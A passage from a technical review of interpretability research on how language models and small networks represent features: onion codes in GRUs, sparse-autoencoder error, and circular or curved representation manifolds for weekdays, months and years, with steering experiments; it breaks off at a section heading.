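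Gurnee and colleagues treat the latents and the curve as two views of the same object. They argue that listing the latents has a "complexity tax" because it breaks one variable into many pieces and interactions. But dictionaries of different sizes had latents with very similar ranges, which suggests that some ways of dividing the curve are more natural than others. The researchers think the start of the line provides a fixed reference point. A uniform circle has no such point, which is why the directions in the artificial-circle tests varied between training runs.

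The choice is therefore partly a matter of convenience. But calling the rays separate features suggests that any two could be active together, which the Monday and Wednesday example rules out. That seems a good reason to treat the weekday circle as one feature, as long as the directions between the days mean something.

### Storing position in magnitude

In the strict sense, a code is nonlinear if no fixed linear map can read it. Garg and colleagues separate the claim that a model stores features linearly from the claim that a later layer can read them linearly. Even when a network stores information by simple addition, a later layer may be unable to read it linearly.

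Suppose symbols A and B have perpendicular vectors of length 1. A network stores a sequence by multiplying the vectors of successive symbols by 1, 0.5 and 0.25, then adding them. The sequence A B A becomes

$$A + 0.5B + 0.25A = 1.25A + 0.5B$$

The network can recover the sequence one symbol at a time:

1. A has the largest coefficient, so the sequence starts with A. Subtracting A leaves $0.25A + 0.5B$.
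2. B now has the largest coefficient, so B comes next. Subtracting $0.5B$ leaves $0.25A$.
3. Only A remains, so A comes last.

This works because each weight is larger than all the later weights combined. Researchers call these codes "onion" representations because each symbol must be peeled off before the next can be read.

Sequences of two symbols show why a linear readout cannot recover the final symbol. If the first symbol has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.5, the amount of A is 0 for BB, 0.5 for BA, 1 for AB and 1.5 for AA. The amount of B is always 1.5 minus the amount of A, so the four sequences lie on a straight line in that order. A threshold halfway along the line separates sequences that start with B from those that start with A. But the final symbols alternate B, A, B, A along the line, and a linear readout can only rise or fall steadily along it, so no threshold on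 the readout can separate sequences that end with B from those that end with A.

An SAE with one latent for A and one for B would reconstruct all of these sequences perfectly. But A B A, A A B and B A A would all activate the same two latents. Only the latents' exact values would distinguish the orders, and an analyst would normally read those values as the strengths of A and B. Raising A's latent from 1 to 1.25 on the sequence A B would add a third symbol instead of making A more intense. Small errors could also change the sequence. Reducing the 1.25 in A B A to 1 removes the last symbol, but the squared error is only about 3% of the vector's squared length. A dictionary could avoid the problem by giving every sequence its own latent, but nine positions and 30 symbols allow about 20 trillion sequences.

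### Onion codes in small recurrent networks

Csordás, Manning and colleagues found nonlinear codes in gated recurrent units (GRUs) in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). A GRU reads one token at a time and stores all its memory in a single state vector. They trained GRUs to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order. The smallest networks repeated at least 95% of sequences perfectly.

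The researchers tested how the networks stored each token by editing the final state vector and checking whether the network then produced the intended sequence. They tried edits that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position, edits that assumed a separate subspace for each pair of adjacent tokens, and edits that swapped token vectors scaled according to position. The table shows the percentage of edits that worked.

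| Numbers in the state vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspace for each adjacent pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Scaled token vectors (onion) | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The onion edit also worked on large networks with clear linear subspaces, so its success alone does not prove that a network uses an onion code. Csordás and colleagues think the edit can imitate those networks because their gates also close in order as the sequence goes on. The evidence for onion codes in the two smallest networks is that the onion edit worked on them and both linear edits failed.

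Direct attempts to read the state support the same conclusion. At size 64, a linear probe recovered 1% of sequences, a small multilayer network recovered 4%, and a probe that read and removed one token at a time recovered 97%. The multilayer network's low score does not show that single-pass decoding is impossible, because a large enough network could in principle carry out all the steps at once.

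These codes are also less tidy than the A B A example. The onion edit learns a separate scale for each number in the state vector, so the same token may point in a somewhat different direction at each position. The differences are evidently too small for a linear probe to use.

An onion code lets a small GRU store sequences with only 30 directions, whereas separate directions for every symbol at every position would require nearly 300 in a space of 64 dimensions. The code works only if the network receives its own output while repeating the sequence, so that it can subtract each token. Without that feedback, networks of size 64 still solved the task, and a linear probe recovered 89% of their sequences. Lack of space therefore did not make the onion code necessary, but the code suited networks that generate output with this feedback.

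### What is known about transformers

Csordás and colleagues suspected that onion codes could also appear in transformers, where many features compete for a limited residual stream, but they did not test this. Lee and colleagues collected counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis in 2026, and the only onion codes among them are in GRUs. Most of their transformer examples are circles and spirals, which may still satisfy Olah's definition.

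Transformers probably have less need for onion codes. Attention can read the vectors of earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to pack a whole sequence into one vector. Most transformers also normalize an activation's overall size before a layer reads it. This would erase the difference between A and A A in the example above, but it would preserve the ratio of A to B in a mixed sequence.

An activation's overall magnitude may still affect processing. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) proposes that direction mainly controls where attention goes, while magnitude affects how intensely later layers process a token and reflects the token's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure. The paper presents this as a working hypothesis for models with standard layer normalization, and it may not extend to the RMSNorm variant that Google's Gemma 2 uses.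 Even if it holds, a link between magnitude and grammatical depth would not show that models store a list of symbols at different scales.

### The part of SAE error that is not linear

Nonlinear features might be found in the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct, which researchers call "dark matter". In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict this error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, with a linear map from the original activation $x$. They used published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted each map on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000.

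Depending on the SAE, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, averaged over its coordinates. A similar regression predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Missing linear features would explain much of this. If the dictionary lacks a feature that has its own direction in the activation, the feature ends up in the error, where a linear map can recover it.

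Engels and colleagues called the remaining part "nonlinear error". In the middle layers they studied, larger dictionaries at a fixed L0 reduced the linear part but left the nonlinear part roughly constant. In some other layers, they also reduced the nonlinear part somewhat. A stronger encoder reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part.

New SAEs trained on each part of the error left 59% of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear part and 54% for the linear part. The latents for the nonlinear part were also about five percentage points less interpretable. Both parts damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so neither is negligible.

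"Nonlinear error" does not mean nonlinear features, however, and a short calculation shows why. Let $Cx + c$ be the best linear prediction of the SAE's output $\hat{x}$ from the activation. Since $x$ predicts itself perfectly, the best linear prediction of the error is $x - (Cx + c)$. Subtracting this from the actual error leaves

$$e_{\text{nonlinear}} = (Cx + c) - \hat{x}$$

This is the negative of the part of the SAE's output that is not a linear function of the activation. An onion code that the SAE reconstructed perfectly would contribute nothing to it. An SAE could still produce a lot of it from ordinary linear features, because the encoder's thresholds discard weak signals and interference can activate the wrong latents.

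Engels and colleagues similarly suggest in an appendix that the SAE itself introduces most of the nonlinear error. To test this, they treated SAE outputs as artificial activations. Their estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with noise added to the reconstruction, but at only 0.14 with noise added to the artificial activation. The method failed on sums of random vectors, so it depends on some structure in the SAE's features.

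Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the paper's summary that about half of the error vector is linearly predictable relies on an average over coordinates with different variances, so the predictable part need not be half of the total variance. They also point out that curvature alone does not force a lasting error, since more directions can approximate a curve more closely. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the fitted trend levels off with 18.6% of the variance unexplained, but that figure is an extrapolation beyond the measured dictionaries.

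Later experiments support the idea that much of the linear part consists of missing features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text and compared them with general-purpose SAEs. The specialized SAEs had smaller errors, and a linear map could predict less of those errors, as one would expect if the specialized SAEs had learned medical features that the general-purpose ones lacked.

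*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) found that SAEs and a different sparse method, which breaks attention into many small heads, tended to make larger errors on the same tokens. The paper suggests that sparse methods share a limitation, but features that are nonlinear, dense or very rare could each produce this pattern.

Standard scores may also understate the total error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a single direction with enormous variance can dominate the score. Its SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of all variance but failed to explain 33% of the variance outside that direction. Across the models it tested, SAEs with 64 active latents left 12% to 33% of this remaining variance unexplained. Handling the dominant direction separately cut this error by about a third in Qwen, but by less than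 5% in the other models.

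## Representation manifolds and where their shapes come from

The circle of weekdays and the curve of character counts are called representation manifolds, bent shapes that each hold one variable but span several directions. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) treats a feature as a metric space, meaning the set of a variable's possible values with a distance between every two of them. The distance between two years is the number of years separating them, and the distance between two calendar dates is the number of days between them by the shorter way round the calendar.

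They then assume that every value $z$ has its own direction $\phi(z)$ in activation space, which changes continuously with $z$. The set of all these directions is the manifold. If the set of values is closed and bounded, the manifold has the same topology as the variable, so an interval becomes a curve that never crosses itself and a circle becomes a closed loop. The assumption doesn't determine the manifold's lengths or how it bends. It also barely constrains the seven weekdays taken alone, because any two sets of seven distinct points have the same topology.

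### Why a curve can need many dimensions

A variable's own dimension is one for years and two for places on a map. The smallest subspace that contains its manifold can have many more. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, keeps the two apart by writing

$$\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + u_2 f_2(z) + \dots + u_d f_d(z)$$

Each $u_k$ is a fixed direction, each $f_k$ is a function of the variable, and $d$ is the dimension of the subspace. For months on a flat circle, $d$ is 2 and the two functions are the cosine and sine of the month's angle. The character-count curve is one-dimensional but lies in a six-dimensional subspace.

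A linear readout of the manifold can compute only weighted sums of the functions $f_k$, plus a constant. On a flat circle, no linear readout can be high in January and July but low in April and October, because its values at opposite months always have the same average. Adding a third direction that rises and falls twice a year makes this readout possible and bends the circle into a saddle. Modell and colleagues suggest, as a working hypothesis, that networks bend their manifolds so that the next layer can read more functions of the variable. Text statistics can explain the same bends without this hypothesis.

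### Reported shapes

Modell and colleagues used an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector, to plot color names and calendar dates. Each set formed a bent loop, with the colors in the order of the color wheel. The researchers had first removed weakly saturated and very bright colors, so the remaining names differed mainly in hue. Color has three dimensions, so a less selective list would probably not have formed a simple loop.

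They also re-examined the GPT-2 representations of years that Engels and colleagues had found. The years lay along an open curve that wound through three dimensions, and their order along it matched the calendar almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.99. The weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B also bent through a third dimension, which was not visible in the original two-dimensional plots.

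Modell's method finds functions of a variable, such as location, that a linear map can predict well from a model's activations. Applied to Llama 2 7B's activations for 17,381 places in the United States, it found functions of location that were easier to predict than latitude or longitude. After Modell rotated the best 32 functions to make each one as sparse as possible, many of them singled out individual states. The model's representation of location is therefore a two-dimensional sheet that bends through dozens of directions. For the release dates of songs, films and books, the most predictable function was nearly the year itself, and further functions separated the decades.

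Distances along a manifold may also be meaningful. Modell and colleagues proved that if the cosine similarity of nearby directions depends only on the distance between their values, then lengths along the manifold are proportional to lengths in the variable. When they tested this on dates, the two kinds of distance had a correlation of 0.97. The test on years failed when they measured distance in plain years, but the correlation rose to 0.99 when they replaced each year with $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose the scale after seeing the first one fail, so it needs to be tested on a model with a different release date.

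### Comparing rival shapes

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, make several shapes compete to fit the same activations. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose a shape and work out the distance $d(y_i, y_j)$ that it implies between every two labels. On a circle, 31 December and 1 January are neighbours. On a line, they are at opposite ends.
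2. Find the linear map $W$ from activations to three dimensions that best reproduces those distances, by minimizing

$$\sum_{i<j}\left(\lVert W(x_i - x_j)\rVert^2 - d(y_i,y_j)^2\right)^2$$

3. Apply $W$ to held-out examples and measure the stress $S$, which is the squared error in the distances divided by the sum of the squared target distances.

The researchers report $-\log S$, so a higher score means a better fit. They tried seven shapes, including lines, logarithmic lines, half circles, full circles and separate clusters. Their prompts described three people with different dates or times, then asked about one of them, such as who took a bus first.

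In all five instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, a circle fitted dates best and a half circle fitted the dates of historical events. A logarithmic line fitted how often people did something, from daily to every few years, although the researchers concede that their labels were spaced logarithmically. A sphere fitted world cities better than a flat map did, scoring 2.29 against 1.93 in Llama 3.2 3B.

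Rival shapes often scored so close together that Tiblias and colleagues needed 500 rounds of resampling to pick the best one. The test may explain some of this closeness. They drew the dates at random, so the held-out sentences mention the same twelve months as the training sentences, and a linear map that has learned where to send each month can do well on new sentences for more than one target shape. However, the method fits random labels much worse. On a task about durations in the same Llama model, the score for a line fell from 2.17 to 0.47 when the researchers randomized the labels.

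### How text statistics produce a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found the same circles and curves in word embeddings. These are simple models that give each word a single vector and learn only from which words appear near each other. Their starting point is a table with one entry for every pair of words:

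$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ near each other, and $P_i$ is the overall frequency of word $i$. The entry is zero if the two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they appear together more often. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that embedding algorithms such as word2vec approximately learn the largest eigenvectors of this table, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

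Now number the months from 0 to 11 and suppose that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are, so that $M_{ij} = C(i-j)$, counting around the year. January and February then have the same entry as July and August. Each row of the table is the row above it shifted by one place, which makes the matrix circulant. To find its eigenvectors, multiply it by a wave that goes through $k$ cycles a year:

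$$\sum_j C(i-j)\cos(30^\circ k j) = \sum_{s=0}^{11} C(s)\cos\big(30^\circ k (i - s)\big) = \lambda_k \cos(30^\circ k i)$$

$$\lambda_k = \sum_{s=0}^{11} C(s)\cos(30^\circ k s)$$

The first step only renames $j$ as $i - s$. The second expands the cosine of a difference into a cosine part and a sine part, and the sine part cancels because a gap of $s$ months forwards has the same entry as a gap of $s$ months backwards. The wave comes out unchanged except for the factor $\lambda_k$, so it is an eigenvector. The same calculation works for sines, with the same eigenvalue. Each cosine and sine pair places the months around a circle, going around once for $k=1$ and twice for $k=2$. Subtracting the average removes the constant wave, $k=0$.

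The sizes of the circles depend on how quickly $C$ falls with distance. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential decay fits Wikipedia well. If the entry shrinks by a factor $q$ with each month of separation, counting every route around the year, then

$$\lambda_k = \frac{1-q^2}{1 - 2q\cos(30^\circ k) + q^2}$$

With $q = 1/2$, $\lambda_1$ is 1.95 and $\lambda_2$ is 1.00. Radii grow with the square root of the eigenvalue, so the first circle is 1.4 times as wide as the second. A plot of the first two components would show 43% of the variance among the months, and the next two would add 22%. A slower decay makes the first circle relatively larger, but with twelve months the ratio of the radii never exceeds 1.93. The third component, which oscillates twice a year, therefore always contributes substantially to the shape, and it produces the saddle in three-dimensional plots of the months.

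*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) tested the month prediction on a small Wikipedia corpus of 17 million words. The distance between two months alone explained 87% of the variation in the table's entries for pairs of months. Exact symmetry would place successive months 30 degrees apart on the first circle and 60 degrees apart on the second, and they were typically 31 and 66 degrees apart.

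Years do not wrap around, so their table is not circulant. Karkada and colleagues solved this case too and found waves that do not complete a whole number of cycles. The slowest wave rises steadily from the earliest year to the latest, the next bends the line into an arch, and faster waves add ripples. Their Wikipedia embeddings follow these curves closely, except for kinks at the two world wars, where the symmetry fails because so many articles discuss those years. US states show the two-dimensional version, with slow waves across the map.

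The same mathematics explains why linear probes recover years and coordinates so well. A sum of sine waves can approximate a steadily rising line, so a probe can recover the year by adding up enough of them. As with the character count, the probe's success doesn't mean the model stores the year along one line.

The theory does not easily explain the logarithmic spacing of years in GPT-2. If statistics depend only on the gap between two years, recent decades should not be stretched relative to earlier ones. Karkada and colleagues saw the predicted shape for years in Gemma 2 2B, so the conflict may come from differences between the models or from the SAE that Modell and colleagues used to extract the year representations from GPT-2.

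### Blanking out the months

The circle does not come only from months appearing near other months. Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry in the Wikipedia table to zero, the value for words that appear together at chance rates, and computed new embeddings. The months still formed a circle in the right order, apart from "May", which they left out of the analysis because it is also a verb. The similarities between the new month vectors were even close to the original entries.

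The experiment was milder than removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, which is how the abstract describes it. Deleting those sentences would have lowered the entries to their minimum of −2 and changed the counts of every other word in the sentences. The experiment also didn't retrain a language model, so the result applies only to word embeddings.

The explanation is that many other words also depend on the season. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose each word $i$ has a favourite time of year $t_i$ and becomes more or less likely as the season $t$ changes:

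$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big)$$

If the season is the only thing that links two words, averaging over the year gives

$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j\,\big(1 + K(t_i - t_j)\big)$$

where $K$ measures how much the two words' seasonal patterns overlap. The whole table of seasonal words is then circulant, and its largest eigenvalues grow with the number of such words. The twelve months account for only 144 entries, so blanking them hardly moves the leading eigenvectors. Compression matters here as well. The embeddings had 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, so they could keep only the strongest patterns in the table, and the season is one of them.

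A smaller experiment by Karkada and colleagues supports this. They kept only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month–month entries blanked, and the circle reappeared. When they used the number words "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words, the months had no clear order. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the theory, because the researchers picked the seasonal words by how their similarity to the months rose and fell in calendar order. However, adding randomly chosen words also reduced the error, though more slowly.

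### When interference helps

Word embeddings do not have to keep features apart by filtering out interference, as the pentagon network did. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* connects the month circle to superposition with a network that can. Its input is a list of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia text. The network compresses this list into fewer dimensions and then rebuilds it. The rebuilt value for word $i$ is

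$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big)$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the word is present, $w_i$ is its direction and $b_i$ is an offset. The sum in the middle is interference from other words. In the pentagon it was pure noise, because the features were independent. Real words are correlated, so interference can be evidence. If "December" is present, "Christmas" is more likely to be present too, and giving the two words similar directions pushes the estimate for "Christmas" up when it should go up.

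The name "Beatles" is a strong example of this effect. The network failed to reconstruct it when it was the only word in the input, but the other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the real passages that contained it. The ReLU and a negative offset still helped by suppressing false positives in passages about similar music that never mentioned the band.

Limited space favours this arrangement, and so does weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. A network that gives each of 10,000 words its own direction of length 1 and filters out the interference has a total squared weight of about 10,000. A network that instead projects the words onto the 1,000 strongest patterns of correlation has a total of 1,000. In a test with twelve artificial features correlated in a ring, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions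 it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction.

With 1,000 dimensions for the Wikipedia words, the months formed a circle. As the researchers added dimensions, the months became perpendicular to one another and the circle disappeared, while the Roman numerals stayed in order up to a larger size. Clusters of related words also weakened in larger spaces, but returned when the researchers added weight decay. If language models behave the same way, a variable could form a circle in a small model and have no visible shape in a larger one trained on the same text. The experiment can't show whether they do, because its networks only reconstruct their input and don't predict the next word.

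### Chords and stars

A table of co-occurrences can have symmetries other than circular symmetry. Storan and colleagues proved more generally that the embedding's coordinates come from the irreducible representations of the table's symmetry group, which are the basic pieces that make up every linear action of the group. For rotations of a ring of months, these pieces are the sines and cosines above, and for rotations of a sphere, they lead to spherical harmonics, the equivalent waves on a sphere.

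A test on 371 chorales by Bach used a more complicated group. The 24 major and minor chords have two kinds of symmetry: moving every note up by the same interval, and turning the intervals upside down, which swaps major and minor. A table that obeys both has only 19 free numbers, and these explained 82% of the variation in the table from the chorales. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much.

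The leading circle follows the circle of fifths, in which neighboring chords are seven semitones apart. The same formula gives this order with a different $C$. Suppose chords five or seven semitones apart often appear together. The entry $C(5)$ has a weight of $\cos 750^\circ$, or 0.87, in the sum for $\lambda_5$, but −0.87 in the sum for $\lambda_1$. The fifth harmonic therefore becomes the largest, and it puts the chords in order of fifths. An analyst who colored the points by pitch and looked for the order C, C sharp, D would have missed the circle.

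The evidence from stars is mixed. Other researchers had found that the activations for 188 stars and constellations lie roughly on a sphere in several large language models. Storan and colleagues also found the higher spherical harmonics, in the predicted order, in five of the seven models. But they had no co-occurrence table for the models' training text, so they used the similarities between activations instead. Their result shows that the activations have the symmetry of the sky, but not whether that symmetry comes from text statistics.

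To look for the source, the researchers tested 24 astronomy books and kept the four whose word statistics matched the objects' true positions in the sky at the 5% significance level. About one book would pass by chance. Embeddings from those four matched the true positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.55, against 0.22 when the researchers shuffled the objects. Some of this match comes from having chosen books that agreed with the sky. Simulations suggest that the embeddings would reach the model's level with 32 to 64 times as much text, an amount that a large training set could plausibly contain.

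### Waves from principal component analysis

Ripples and arches can also appear in data where no one would expect a meaningful curve. One example is a random walk in a space with very many dimensions, where each year's vector is the previous year's vector plus an independent random step. In the limit of many steps, the first principal component is half a cosine wave and explains 61% of the variance, and the second is a full cosine wave and explains 15%. Plotting the second against the first gives an exact parabola, because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$.

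*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns of this effect in plots of how networks change during training. A turning point in such a plot does not necessarily mark a real event, and the researchers relied on theirs only because a separate measure of the network's errors showed the same trend. Archaeologists and ecologists call the arch the horseshoe effect. *Distance Correlation Methods for Discovering Associations in Large Astrophysical Databases* (2013) reports it in astronomical data and lists reducing many dimensions to two among the possible causes.

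For dates, years and counts, this makes a rippled curve weaker evidence. Whenever similarity falls smoothly with distance, principal component analysis will return slow waves first and faster ones later. The ripples alone are therefore not evidence that a network bent the curve to make more functions readable, although later layers could still read those functions from it. A closed loop is slightly more informative than an arch, because the two ends of a random walk stay far apart, and a loop appears only if the activations for December resemble those for January. The size of each wave is also informative, because the theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts it from text, and that prediction could have been wrong.

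### Whether an origin in the data makes a shape an artifact

Word embeddings have month circles even though they do no calendar arithmetic, so a month circle in a language model may also be a leftover of word statistics that the model never uses. Finding a circle is therefore no evidence that the model computes with it, because the circle would probably be there anyway.

A representation's shape can come from the training text and still be used by the model. Everything a model learns from text comes from the text, including whatever it uses, and later layers can use a shape regardless of what produced it. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses its character-count curve to decide where to break lines.

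Shapes can also arise when the inputs have no correlations. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, the researchers trained a small network to predict the direction from one US city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities co-occurred more often than any others. The network still learned a map, and a linear probe predicted the locations of held-out cities with an $R^2$ of 0.98. When the researchers kept only the two map coordinates and replaced the rest of each city's vector with its average, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. Removing the coordinates instead reduced it to 22%. The map does come from the training data, since the correct answers encode it, but the network plainly uses it to compute directions.

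The paper suggests checking whether a shape matches how often its parts occur together, to tell whether it comes from those frequencies or from the task. A mismatch would point to a shape that the task required. A match is weak evidence either way because both causes can be present. Months, for example, follow each other in text and also come up in questions about dates.

The effect of context is better evidence against a purely statistical account. A word embedding has one vector for "May", and the verb "may" pulls it away from its place among the months. Karkada and colleagues found a similar displacement in Gemma 2 2B when the prompt was only the name of the month. When the prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the distortion faded from layer to layer. Tiblias and colleagues gave models the same sentences about birthdays, followed by different questions. The activations at the end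 of the prompt formed a circle of dates when the question was who was oldest, but separate clusters when it was who was born in a given season. Fixed co-occurrence statistics can explain the circle that the models start from, but not why its shape changes with the question.

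## Whether the weekday circle is a continuous variable

Seven points can lie on a perfect circle even if the arcs between them mean nothing, in which case the circle is just an ordered arrangement of seven labels. Whether weekdays are better described as one feature or as seven therefore depends partly on those arcs. The circle represents time of the week as a continuous variable if "late on Monday night" produces an activation between Monday and Tuesday and the model uses it as a time between them.

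*Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) sets two requirements for a continuous circle. Natural inputs must produce activations between the days, and those intermediate activations must affect the model's behavior as intermediate values should. A circle can meet either requirement without the other. A model might place "late on Monday" part of the way to Tuesday without any later layer using the difference. Or an artificial activation between two days might produce a sensible blend of outputs, even though no text would produce that activation.

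### The case for continuity

Engels and colleagues found that the points in their SAE plots sat in tight groups at the days, with only the "weekend" tokens in Mistral 7B falling between neighbouring days. To look for intermediate values, they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They projected the activations at layer 30 of 32 onto the top two principal components of the activations for the plain day names. "Very early" shifted each day towards the day before, and "very late" towards the day after. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect.

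The shifts go in the right direction, but this experiment didn't test whether the model uses them. In a separate experiment, Engels and colleagues moved layer-5 activations to positions all over the plane and found that the model's answer depended on the angle. But they recorded only the highest-scoring day at each position, so their map would divide into sectors whether or not the model distinguishes positions within a sector.

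Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied the arcs by fitting curves through the days. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask Llama 3.1 8B 49 questions such as what day is two days after Monday. Take the activation at the last token, at layer 28 of 32, and average the activations that share a correct answer.
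2. Reduce the activations to 64 principal components and fit a periodic cubic spline, which is a smooth closed curve that passes exactly through the seven averages.
3. Fit a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. Taking square roots first makes ordinary distance a reasonable measure of how much two such lists differ.

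They then checked whether distances between activations match distances along the output curve. The table gives the correlations for weekdays and three other variables.

| Variable | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The weekday correlation is weak evidence about the arcs because it compares two fitted curves. Of its 91 points, 84 are interpolated, and their outputs come from the second curve, not from running the model at those positions. Any two closed curves through seven evenly spaced points in the same order will have nearly proportional distances. For ages, Wurgaft and colleagues compared only measured averages, but they still measured distance along the curves. If any two curves pass through the ages in order and in fairly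 even steps, the distances along them will have a correlation close to 1.

Their steering experiment runs the model at intermediate positions. For each pair of days, they replaced the layer-28 activation with 50 successive points along the curve and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. As they steered from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they steered along a straight line instead, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Curved steering also kept outputs closer to the output curve, with a cumulative departure of 0.34 for weekdays and 0.36 for months, compared with 0.93 and 1.09 for straight-line steering.

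Curved steering changed only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while straight-line steering replaced the whole activation with a blend of averages. Some of curved steering's advantage may come from this difference rather than from the path. The curve also passes through the Tuesday and Wednesday averages by construction, which makes the order of the days less surprising. Between two days, the output was a mixture of both, which could mean a time near midnight, uncertainty about the day, or just a blend of two answers.

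### Seven regions of low sensitivity

Gupta and colleagues steered much earlier in the network. They fitted the same kind of curve to Llama 3.1 8B's activations at layer 2, then moved the weekday token in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." For a prompt about day $s$, the steered activation was

$$x = a + \sigma(u) - c_s$$

where $a$ is the original activation, $c_s$ is the average for day $s$, and $\sigma(u)$ is a point on the curve. They measured the effect at the end of the sentence, both in the output and at layer 28. Equal steps along the curve had very unequal effects. Near each day almost nothing changed, and in the arc between two days everything changed quickly.

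They interpret this pattern using earlier work on how networks respond to small disturbances. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) interpolated between activations after the first layer and found large regions where small changes hardly affect the output. Untrained networks don't have these regions, and the boundaries between them sharpen with training and model size. If low sensitivity marks activations that normally occur in a model, then finding seven such regions suggests that only the activations for the days themselves normally occur, not the points between them.

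To map these regions, Gupta and colleagues computed the Jacobian at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre. The Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each number at layer 28 changes with each number at layer 2. The low-sensitivity regions stretched outwards along the radius through each day, like spokes. The table shows how many times more sensitive layer 28 was to changes made between the days than to changes made at the days.

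| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the space of the days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The difference is large only for movement along the ring. If the arcs were entirely out of distribution, one would expect higher sensitivity in every direction, but this general increase is modest in Llama and Mistral and absent in GPT-2 XL.

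Intermediate values are also unlikely to appear as early as layer 2. Each weekday name is a single token in these models, so the input at that position is always one of seven fixed vectors, and context has had only two layers in which to change it. A representation of "late on Monday" could still form in later layers. The sensitivity map therefore shows that the model starts from seven separate states, but not that the variable stays discrete throughout the network.

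### Why early and late steering disagree

Gupta and colleagues reproduced both results on the arithmetic questions from Wurgaft and colleagues. The output changed smoothly when they steered the answer position at layer 28, and in steps when they steered the weekday token at layer 2. Their explanation is that the last few layers turn an activation into output scores almost directly, while a change at layer 2 passes through many layers that can suppress or amplify it.

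For example, suppose the score for Tuesday starts 4 points above the score for Wednesday and ends 4 points below it, changing evenly along the arc. If only these two days matter, Tuesday's probability is $1/(1+e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the gap in scores. This probability is 88% a quarter of the way along, 69% at two fifths and 50% at the middle. If the intervening layers multiply the gap by five, it is above 99.9% at a quarter of the way and still 98% at two fifths, so nearly all of the change happens close to the middle.

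A smooth response to steering in late layers is weak evidence for a continuous variable, because two unrelated answers, such as "Tuesday" and "cat", would probably blend just as smoothly near the output, even though there is no concept between them.

The two experiments also change different tokens, which is unavoidable in the arithmetic task. Steering the weekday token gives the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and never by layer 22, whereas steering the answer position does nothing before layer 18. A cleaner test of depth keeps the intervention fixed and measures the effect at different layers. After steering at layer 2, the contrast between days and arcs grew steadily from layer 3 to layer 31. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) relies on the same tendency when it disturbs layer 2 and measures near the end of the network, because stable regions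 show up more clearly when more layers separate the two.

### Time of day

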